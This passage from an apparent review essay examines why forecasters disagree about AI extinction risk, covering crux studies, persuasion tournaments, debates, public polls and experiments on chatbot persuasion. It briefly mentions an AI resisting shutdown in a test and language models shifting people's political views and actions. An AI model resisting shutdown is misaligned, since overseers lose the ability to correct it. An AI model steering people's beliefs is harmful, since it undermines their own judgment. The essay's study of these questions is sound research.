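| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
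| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two groups share at least one important question, the METR question, though most of their uncertainties probably differ. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top questions don't overlap, apart from each having one about its own side's opinions, but they ranked the questions by raw value of information. That measure puts the METR question eighth for the skeptics. If the questions are ranked by percent of maximum, which they consider easier to interpret, it comes second for the skeptics and is still in the concerned group's top five.

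The result for economic growth surprised the researchers, since people who argue about AI often treat a boom as the first sign of something bigger. More than half of the participants on each side saw little connection between the question about 4% growth and AI risk. Many didn't regard such growth as clearly related to AI, and many didn't find it remarkable, since the US economy grew that fast in the late 1990s. The question of whether world output would jump by more than 15% in some year before 2070 scored 8.93% with the concerned group, far more than any question about 2030, and 0.02% with the skeptics. Ten participants thought a jump that large would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

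Each group's best question about 2030 was whether people it trusts would change their minds. If three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. One skeptic, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so whatever persuaded them might not persuade Gus.

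Participants probably assume that if someone whose reasoning they trust has changed their mind by 2030, a good reason must have turned up. The researchers doubt that participants would simply defer to their friends. The question is therefore informative but not very useful as a crux, because it leaves open what the good reason would be. It is also slightly circular for the skeptics, since nine of the 11 belonged to the group of superforecasters whose opinion they were forecasting.

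Such questions can also widen disagreements. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate was close to zero, wouldn't change it in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 points to about 33.

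### How much the design can support

With only 11 people on each side, different recruits could have produced different rankings. The researchers tested this by drawing new groups of 11 at random from each side's participants, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions again each time. The concerned group's top questions held up well. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but the order of most lower-ranked questions was largely noise. This method can show how much the rankings depend on particular participants, but not what kinds of people the recruiters missed.

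The study also reports which question would remove the most uncertainty for each individual. For the median person, that question would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptical group. The top questions about 2030 in the group rankings would remove 2.43% and 1.15%. Some of the difference arises because people have different cruxes. But the individual figures are probably too high, because each is the highest of more than 30 mostly hurried answers, and some of those will be highest by mistake.

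Almost all the skeptics were superforecasters, and none of the concerned participants were, so the study can't show whether a difference between the sides came from their views on AI or from their habits as forecasters. It also provides little evidence about skeptics who build AI systems for a living. The researchers chose people from the two ends of the range of opinion, which left out those in between, who may be the easiest to persuade.

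The skeptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, and much of the extra material was designed to worry them. The study is therefore a fairly good test of whether skeptics become concerned when they hear the case for AI risk at length, and these 11 mostly did not. It is a weaker test of whether concerned people would become less concerned if they gave the opposing case the same attention.

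The study had no control group of similar people who made forecasts over the same two months but didn't join the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out and politicians had begun to talk about AI, which could also have changed forecasts, so nobody can tell how much the discussion changed them. The discussion may have had no effect, or the news may have cancelled its effect out, for example if the discussion made concerned people more worried while the political response reassured them. The participants' own explanations help, but people aren't always right about why they changed their minds.

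Calculating the "no" forecasts (people's estimates if an event doesn't happen) instead of asking for them saves time but magnifies small errors when the event is likely. Suppose you put catastrophe at 20%, think an event is 80% likely, and say your estimate would be 21% if it happened. Your implied estimate if it doesn't happen is 16%. If you had said 22%, it would be 12%. Few people could defend choosing 21% over 22% after ten minutes' thought, but that choice changes the implied estimate by four points.

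The researchers also asked about each event separately, so the study can't show how several answers together would affect the disagreement. This matters for its main negative finding, that events by 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Any single question would close perhaps 5% to 10% of the gap, but a run of alarming or reassuring events might close far more. When McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about four events at once, the superforecasters expected their estimates to rise roughly tenfold if all four happened.

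A single question can settle most of a large disagreement. For the invented pair Lena and Omar, learning whether explosive growth happens would settle nearly everything. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to help much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Real disputes may seldom be as simple as Lena and Omar's, but the evidence for this covers only the participants and questions that Rosenberg and colleagues studied.

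Open Philanthropy funded the study and recommended reading material and participants concerned about AI risk. Its researchers were also to judge several of the questions. There is no sign that this distorted the forecasts, but a skeptic could reasonably want a different judge.

### Choices for anyone repeating it

The organizers of a new collaboration should first decide whether they want to understand a disagreement or measure whether discussion reduces it. To understand one, they could use fewer people. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest choosing participants who work well together, giving them research assistants, and having them meet in person over a longer period. Four people who spend a month on one crux might get further than 22 who spend ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes. But results from four people chosen because they work well together would not generalize.

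Measuring the effect of discussion requires more participants and a control group, which would take little time. If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants worked about 1,200 hours in total. Members of a control group would only have to give estimates, with reasons, at the start and end, which might take two hours each. At that rate, a control group of 100 would have taken 200 hours, a sixth of the participants' time. Organizers should recruit everyone first and then randomly choose who joins the discussion, since people who volunteer for 80 hours of argument may differ from those who volunteer for two.

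Recruiters should also look for worried superforecasters and skeptical machine learning researchers, so that opinion doesn't line up with profession. They should include some people with estimates between 1% and 10%. Each side should get a reading list written by the other, and the organizers should pay both sides for the same number of hours and check who did the reading.

A better test of understanding would be for each participant to write a page defending the other side's view. The organizers could mix these pages with genuine ones and ask members of that side to pick out the imitations. If they can't, the writers understand the view well. Otherwise, they can explain how they spotted the imitations, which would show what the writers missed and could itself reveal a crux.

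It would be worth asking forecasters directly about both outcomes of each event and showing them any conflict between their answers. After choosing the best three questions, the organizers could ask for a credence under each of the eight combinations of answers, though this would be too tedious for more than a few questions. They should also decide how to rank the questions before seeing the forecasts, since the METR question's place among the skeptics' cruxes depends on the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute published its participants' forecasts and its code, so other people can try different rankings. A new project should publish both too.

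Some of the questions should resolve within a few months, while the participants are still involved. These probably won't be the strongest cruxes, because people who disagree about 2100 tend to have similar expectations for the next few months. But the answers would let the organizers check whether participants change their views as they said they would, and would give the opponents new evidence to argue about. One of the scientists surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that the joint studies had shown when each collaborator's intuition holds. The 22 participants in 2023 had no results of their own and could learn only from each other's arguments.

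## Testing whether argument and discussion change beliefs

In the 2023 study, eight weeks of argument did little to bring the two sides' views closer together. That study had only 22 participants, but researchers have also measured people's views on AI risk before and after a tournament, a short reading and a public talk.

### Four months of argument between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them specialists in AI. Karger described its four stages to 80,000 Hours:

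1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that each contained both kinds of people, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants also wrote their reasons at every stage. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes, which gave people a reason to be persuasive.

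One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median answers were:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters' shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high at the end, compared with 12 times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash".

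Even the experts' change may not have come from good arguments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought the dropouts were a big problem for measuring changes in belief, though not for the final medians. He also said the experts might have been reacting to news about growing interest in AI safety.

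Experts may also have felt outnumbered. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, points out that 88 superforecasters but only 27 AI experts answered the question about AI extinction. He suspects that this created mild peer pressure. On a question about the cost of the largest AI experiment, the experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament, much closer to the superforecasters' view. Perhaps only a handful of experts answered it, since just two AI specialists answered a similar optional question. On a related question, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. That was too low, since by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, so the experts may have been persuaded to abandon a better forecast.

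### Whether better discussion would have helped

Participants had many complaints about the discussion. McCluskey thought it stopped being very useful after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI will go from human to superhuman abilities, but the organizers spread people's attention over 59 questions. Karger read the forum conversations as they happened and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher, and the conversation would make no progress.

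Some arguments did change people's minds. One expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't considered and correcting misreadings of the questions. McCluskey's main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. The problem seemed solvable to this person after McCluskey pointed them to work on causality by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But McCluskey thought this person probably had several similar cruxes that never came up.

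McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI will become this century. A survey after the tournament offers a rough check. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay by Scott Alexander, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1% when assuming that AGI exists by 2070. If the experts stayed at 3%, their estimate would be three times the superforecasters' instead of eight times. Agreement about AGI would therefore still leave about half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

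Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the results, as with forecasts about 2100. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This isn't strong evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially would forecast the same way. But these participants overestimated other participants' long-run estimates of AI risk, which is harder to explain without some bias.

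Both groups thought AI was a priority for additional resources, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The results also led at least one reader, Alexander, to lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, because so many good forecasters disagreed with him. He would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account of the forecasters' arguments had impressed him more.

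### Short readings for AI researchers

If months of discussion change little, a few minutes of reading probably won't change much either. Field randomly assigned each AI researcher in the survey one of four texts. Three were warnings by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

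The slight rise in concern wasn't statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are stable and resist persuasion. The study has an advantage over the tournament because some people read an article that wasn't meant to worry them. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

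### A talk at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found larger changes among members of the public. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded.

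About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
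| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers would change their minds the most, since more of the arguments are new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. However, only two of the ten experts moved at all, and if each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time.

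The event had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Some may also have felt pressure to give a higher answer after listening to Soares for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. A skeptic who gave an equally good talk might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction.

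The motion at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards.

LeCun and Mitchell won by the usual rules of such debates, but a net change of three points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A third of the audience could have switched sides, with nearly as many going one way as the other. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record a drop in someone's confidence from 90% to 60%. The motion was ambiguous too, because someone who agreed with LeCun, Tegmark and Bengio could have voted either way. LeCun argued that AI poses no existential threat because people will make it safe, while Tegmark and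 Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would make it safe.

### Arguments shown to the public

Some of the changes at these events may have been noise. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* illustrates this best. It reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person gave a probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a probability again. One argument was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

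In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates of AI risk, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The dummy argument was among the least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

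Answers entered with a slider changed more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake this for people changing their minds. It probably doesn't explain the result at Harvard, though, because random errors should lower answers about as often as they raise them.

In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. The organizers of a persuasion study can therefore partly determine the result by choosing which counterarguments people see.

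Other studies of the public found more change. *Paper Summary*, which describes a study of Americans and Dutch people, reports that news articles and videos raised awareness of the risk of extinction from AI. But the study had no comparison group, since everyone saw the same kind of material, and people can become aware of an argument without believing its conclusion. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence.

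### Conversations with language models

Unlike a printed argument, a language model can answer each person's own objections. Most of the recent experiments on this concern politics or conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes research in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot politely replied to those reasons, which weakened their belief. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This suggests that finding out what a belief rests on helps, as long as you have evidence about it.

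But tailoring an argument to a person doesn't always help. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, reports on a study in which AI moderated people's political views, but highly customized messages and long conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. The two results may differ because many conspiracy theories make claims that facts can refute, while political opinions often depend on values or predictions. AI risk is probably in between. A chatbot could correct someone who thinks that no AI has ever resisted being shut down in a test, but it has no comparable evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

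Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that language models can also change behavior. That makes persuasion an even worse measure of whether a discussion has helped people find the truth. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a model tried to shift people's beliefs over at least three exchanges, and some people, chosen at random, first saw a warning about AI persuasion. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the warning, but not how much of the change among unwarned people came from the conversation, because everyone had one.

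### What would count as evidence for a crux method

Suppose researchers bring together people who disagree about AI risk, have them look for cruxes for two hours and find that their estimates are 20% closer afterwards. The method might deserve the credit, but so might the conversation itself, the news or the experience of answering the same question twice. To separate these, the researchers could randomly assign pairs of opponents to three groups:

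- One group looks for cruxes for two hours.
- Another has an ordinary discussion for two hours, with the same moderators and reading material.
- The third only gives estimates, at the same times as the others.

If the gap between participants' beliefs shrinks by 20% in the group using double crux, 15% in the group having an ordinary discussion and 5% in the group with no discussion, then discussion accounts for ten percentage points and the crux method for only five. The comparison with ordinary discussion is essential because someone deciding whether to teach double crux wants to know whether it works better than just talking.

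The 2022 tournament, the 2023 study, the Harvard event and the Munk Debate all lacked a group like that. CFAR's informal workshop comparison came closer, although looking for cruxes wasn't the only difference between its two groups. The experiment that compared crux discussions with debates used AI models instead of people.

A trial comparing two groups would need about 64 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 175 pairs in each to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The 2023 study had enough people for 11 pairs at a time. Researchers could recruit students more easily than specialists, and the Harvard results suggest that newcomers would change their beliefs more, but a method that helps newcomers may not help people who have already heard the arguments.

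The researchers should also measure more than agreement. They could ask each person to predict how the other would react to a piece of evidence, and then check the prediction with the other person. A crux method might do much better than ordinary discussion on this test even if it didn't bring anyone's views closer together. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, in case people drift back to their old views.

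### An adversarial collaboration with AI assistance

Psychologists have used AI to find the cruxes of a dispute that they could then settle with data. For *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. The question was whether people overestimate it even more when that minority is also a minority in their own community. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the 2022 tournament, was one of the collaborators.

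Language models extracted and organized each side's claims, then suggested experiments that might test the main disagreements. The researchers refined these suggestions into two preregistered experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities to separate the two effects. People generally overestimated how common minorities were, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. The two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses after seeing the results.

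This is much better than the convergence in either study of AI risk, but it came after the researchers saw new data, which they could collect without waiting decades. Mellers and colleagues also did not compare the result with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the two camps might have converged just as much if people had designed the experiments without AI.

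## Judging whether the disagreement rests on a few cruxes or on whole worldviews

The psychologists who studied faces in a crowd disagreed about a few claims that experiments could test, but the dispute over AI risk may be different. On the crux hypothesis, people's estimates of the risk differ because they disagree about a few specific claims, such as how hard alignment is. On the worldview hypothesis, people differ in more general ways, such as how far they trust theoretical arguments, and would still disagree about AI even if someone settled those claims.

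### What each hypothesis predicts

If the crux hypothesis is right, people who assume the same answers to the main cruxes should give similar estimates of the risk. If the worldview hypothesis is right, most of the gap between their estimates should remain, and a person's answers to unrelated questions should lean the same way. For example, people who are pessimistic about alignment should also tend to be pessimistic about nuclear war.

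Suppose Maya thinks an AI catastrophe is 23% likely and Leo thinks it is 0.7% likely. Maya gives a 70% chance that alignment is hard and a 60% chance that AI's abilities will grow abruptly. Leo gives each of these 5%, and both people treat the two claims as independent. Here is what they might say when an interviewer asks them to suppose particular answers:

| Supposition | Crux pattern (both people) | Worldview pattern, Maya | Worldview pattern, Leo |
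|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| Only one is true | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Neither is true | 0.1% | 12% | 0.65% |
| Overall | Maya 23%, Leo 0.7% | 23% | 0.7% |

In the crux pattern, Maya and Leo agree in every row and disagree only about which row describes the real world. In the worldview pattern, their estimates differ by a factor of 15 to 20 in every row. Each person's overall estimate is the same in both patterns, so an interviewer who asked only for those estimates couldn't tell which pattern applied.

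Suppose that out of 100 people, half think alignment is hard and half think a nuclear war is likely this century. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 25 people will hold both. If 40 people hold both (a correlation of 0.6), something more general probably connects the two opinions.

A disagreement can rest partly on worldviews and partly on a few cruxes. Leo's distrust of theory may lead him to doubt both that alignment is hard and that progress will be abrupt. His answers to the two questions would then be correlated, but he might still agree with Maya if events proved him wrong about both. Evidence about the cruxes could then end the dispute, even though argument would achieve little.

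### What the two groups expected in the long run

In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 near 90%. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, but they expected such an outcome at very different times.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
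| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%.)

The skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI by 2100 in a way that badly reduced human well-being. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group thought 12% likely and the skeptics 0.02%. General optimism among the skeptics can't explain this pattern, but a belief that the world changes slowly might.

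The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. When the researchers asked how this could take centuries longer than building powerful AI, skeptics said that some important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars have, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. The median skeptic saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

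Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed mainly about four things:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The four drivers look like cruxes, since each is a claim about the world that could be right or wrong. But any one of them might explain only a small part of the gap between the groups. Gus, a skeptic, gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. Moving from 15% to certainty would multiply someone's estimate of that route to extinction by less than seven, while the groups' medians differ by a factor of about 170. The researchers identified the drivers from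 people's forecasts and written reasons. They never asked anyone to forecast assuming the same answers to all four, which would have shown how much disagreement remained.

### Evidence of differences beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the dispute had roots outside AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Many skeptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group more often started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and found it extraordinary to expect people to survive alongside something smarter than them.

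The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Skeptics tended to doubt that anyone could predict the future by reasoning through several theoretical steps. Blake, for example, said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Concerned participants put more weight on such reasoning because they thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that skeptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group asked what would have to go right for it to survive.

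These are good descriptions of how people argued, but they don't show that the habits caused the estimates. Someone who has concluded that AI is dangerous for other reasons may become more patient with theories that support that conclusion. Some of the skeptics' habits may also come from their experience as superforecasters.

The 2022 tournament provides better evidence that people's answers to different questions lean the same way. Its experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters did for every extinction risk they considered, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The worldview hypothesis predicts this, although people who choose to study catastrophes are probably already more worried about them. The difference was much larger for AI than for the other risks, so a general outlook can explain only part of it.

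The 2023 groups can't provide a fair test of this prediction because the researchers chose people with extreme estimates. Suppose 100 people have independent opinions on two claims, with 25 people holding each combination. If you recruit only those with the highest and lowest estimates of the risk, you'll get the 25 who believe both claims and the 25 who believe neither. The two opinions will then look perfectly correlated, even though they are independent in the full group.

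Field found two clusters of opinion, which he called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", even though he didn't choose people for extreme views. Average agreement with the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly was 3.4 out of 5 among people who wanted AGI soon, and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. But the statements in each cluster are closely related, and Field selected the ones with the strongest correlations for his diagram. A single crux, such as whether AI will ever have goals of its own, could therefore produce most of a cluster.

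Carlsmith's premises allow a rough check with claims that are less alike. Among Carlsmith and the ten individual reviewers who answered every premise up to disempowerment, people who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think AI would permanently disempower humanity if things went badly (rank correlation about 0.8). But the correlation between expecting advanced AI by 2070 and expecting it to do great damage is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with 11 people. Even the strong correlation may have a specific cause, because anyone who imagines a very capable, deceptive AI will think it both hard to align and hard to stop.

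### The argument that there is no middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case that the disagreement rests on whole worldviews. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that it is hard to find a consistent position between theirs and *AI 2027*'s. They think each side has its own account of how technology affects society, with assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions that support one another in a "tight bundle", so someone who takes pieces from both may contradict themselves. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

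One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a question they often hear from the *AI 2027* side, about what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will be much like 2025. The other side then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are useful only to someone who already accepts the other worldview, because people and institutions could still bring about very different futures.

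The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had already replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agreed that the biggest disagreement was "paradigmatic", but also traced it to a specific claim. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this isn't a crux for them, because better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI.

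The two sides also cite different facts about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to hospitals and courts, which still mostly use decades-old statistical methods for decisions about individuals. The AI Futures Project replied that the most eager users set the pace, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both observations could be true. The two sides disagree about which kind of adoption matters, so agreeing on a forecast of the number of users wouldn't settle the dispute.

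Both sides also expected AI to master benchmarks soon, but they disagreed about what that would show. In the joint *Asterisk* article, Narayanan and Kapoor thought benchmark scores were weak evidence of how easy a job is to automate, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thought some of the benchmarks were important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

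But Narayanan and Kapoor's own views seem to depend on each other less than their argument suggests. They say their economic case (that AI will spread slowly) has little overlap with their safety case (that people can control AI without solving alignment). Someone could consistently accept one without the other, which is already a kind of middle ground. Recursive self-improvement may be a crux for them after all, since they admit it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

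The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor 75% allies and 25% opponents. The two sides later agreed about what strong AGI within a decade would mean, as the crux hypothesis predicts when people start from the same assumption, but they still disagreed about how to control such a system. The podcast debates in *Why They Disagree* were mostly about causal claims and forecasts, and rarely about values. If worldviews cause the disagreement, they are probably views about how the world works rather than about what is good.

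### Differences in mindset

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a different account. He wanted to explain why machine learning researchers seemed so calm when about half of those in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI. He suggested four differences in mindset:

- **Caution.** Some people think caution means making modest predictions, while others think it means preparing for the worst. Bensinger borrows an example from Yudkowsky about a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will cross it, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number.
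- **Alarms.** Some people are waiting for a sign of danger that everyone will recognize. Bensinger doubts that one will come before it is too late.
- **Familiarity.** Many researchers treat AGI as another machine learning system, like the Go-playing program AlphaGo, although few would claim outright that the two are alike in the ways that matter.
- **Distance.** People think about human extinction more abstractly than they think about the death of someone they know.

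Most of the four items on this list concern how people respond to a risk, not how large they think it is. Two researchers could both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and still disagree about whether to wait for an alarm. The habit of treating AGI as familiar seems the most likely of the four to help explain why one person's estimate is 20% and another's is 0.12%.

A reader suggested that people differ mainly in how willing they are to draw strong conclusions from abstract arguments without direct evidence. This is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues saw in their participants. The reader also doubted that most machine learning researchers have any stable belief about extinction from AI for a survey to measure. If they don't, asking them to suppose the answers to a few cruxes won't reveal much, because their estimates may change for no particular reason.

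Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, so he is partly explaining why other people disagree with him. Skeptics have their own explanations, such as Blake's view that concerned people found it much easier to imagine catastrophic futures than harmless ones. Either explanation could be correct without showing who is right about the risk.

### What the 5% result can and can't support

In the 2023 study, learning the answer to the best shared question would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't conclude from this that the disagreement rests on worldviews and that specific facts hardly matter. They noted that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100, and that they may have missed better questions.

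The inference also leaves out how several cruxes combine. Suppose two people share a worldview and disagree only about four independent premises, which roughly match the four drivers. Both think a catastrophe will happen if and only if all four premises are true. The concerned person gives each premise a 67% probability, and the skeptic gives each 18.6%.

| Premises they suppose to be true | Concerned | Skeptic |
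|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| One | 30% | 0.6% |
| Two | 45% | 3.5% |
| Three | 67% | 19% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

After supposing that one premise is true, they are further apart in percentage points than before, and even after supposing three they are far from agreement. So even when cruxes explain the whole gap, it can remain whichever premise they suppose on its own. The participants in 2023 supposed only one premise at a time.

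This doesn't fully explain the 5%. If one of the four premises turned out to be false, both people would drop to zero and agree. If we use a compromise between their probabilities, we would expect a question that settled one premise to close about 40% of the gap in percentage points. But the 2030 questions, including the METR question, don't settle any of the four drivers.

Someone with a very low credence can't consistently expect a large increase, so skeptics' small updates aren't evidence that the disagreement rests on whole worldviews. The 5% figure describes only the median pair. For Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, the same question was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement on the study's logarithmic measure. Riley gave an alarming report a 55% chance and would lower their risk estimate to about 24% without one, while Flint gave it a 1% chance.

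The study's one question with a later deadline gives mixed evidence. Every concerned participant gave at least a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and no skeptic gave more than 11.2%. If such growth happened, the median credence in catastrophe would still be 26% among the concerned and 0.5% among the skeptics, so most of the gap would remain even if both groups expected the growth. But the concerned participants agreed less about the effect of such growth than they should have if they shared a tight bundle of beliefs. Six thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make it more likely.

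The best evidence on the combined effect of several events comes from McCaslin and colleagues, whose superforecasters expected their estimates of AI risk to rise tenfold if four alarming developments all happened. Their initial estimates were so low that the average would probably still be below 3%. This somewhat favors the worldview hypothesis, although the four events were only signs of danger and didn't settle the underlying cruxes.

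Overall, the evidence suggests that general habits of thought affect how people answer the cruxes, but it doesn't show that people who agreed on those answers would still disagree about AI risk.

### Data that would separate the hypotheses

The most direct test would be to ask both sides how likely they think catastrophe is under each of the 16 combinations of answers to the four drivers. If the factor of 170 between the medians fell to two or three within most combinations, the drivers would explain nearly all of the disagreement. If it fell only to 50, they would explain little. Researchers would have to describe each combination in enough detail that both sides pictured the same world.

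The cruxes would also have to leave the ultimate question open, or agreement would be automatic. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* excludes any crux whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. This rules out "Society fails to prevent a catastrophe", since anyone who supposes it has already supposed the answer, but allows "Governments take more than a year to restrict a system that has killed 1,000 people".

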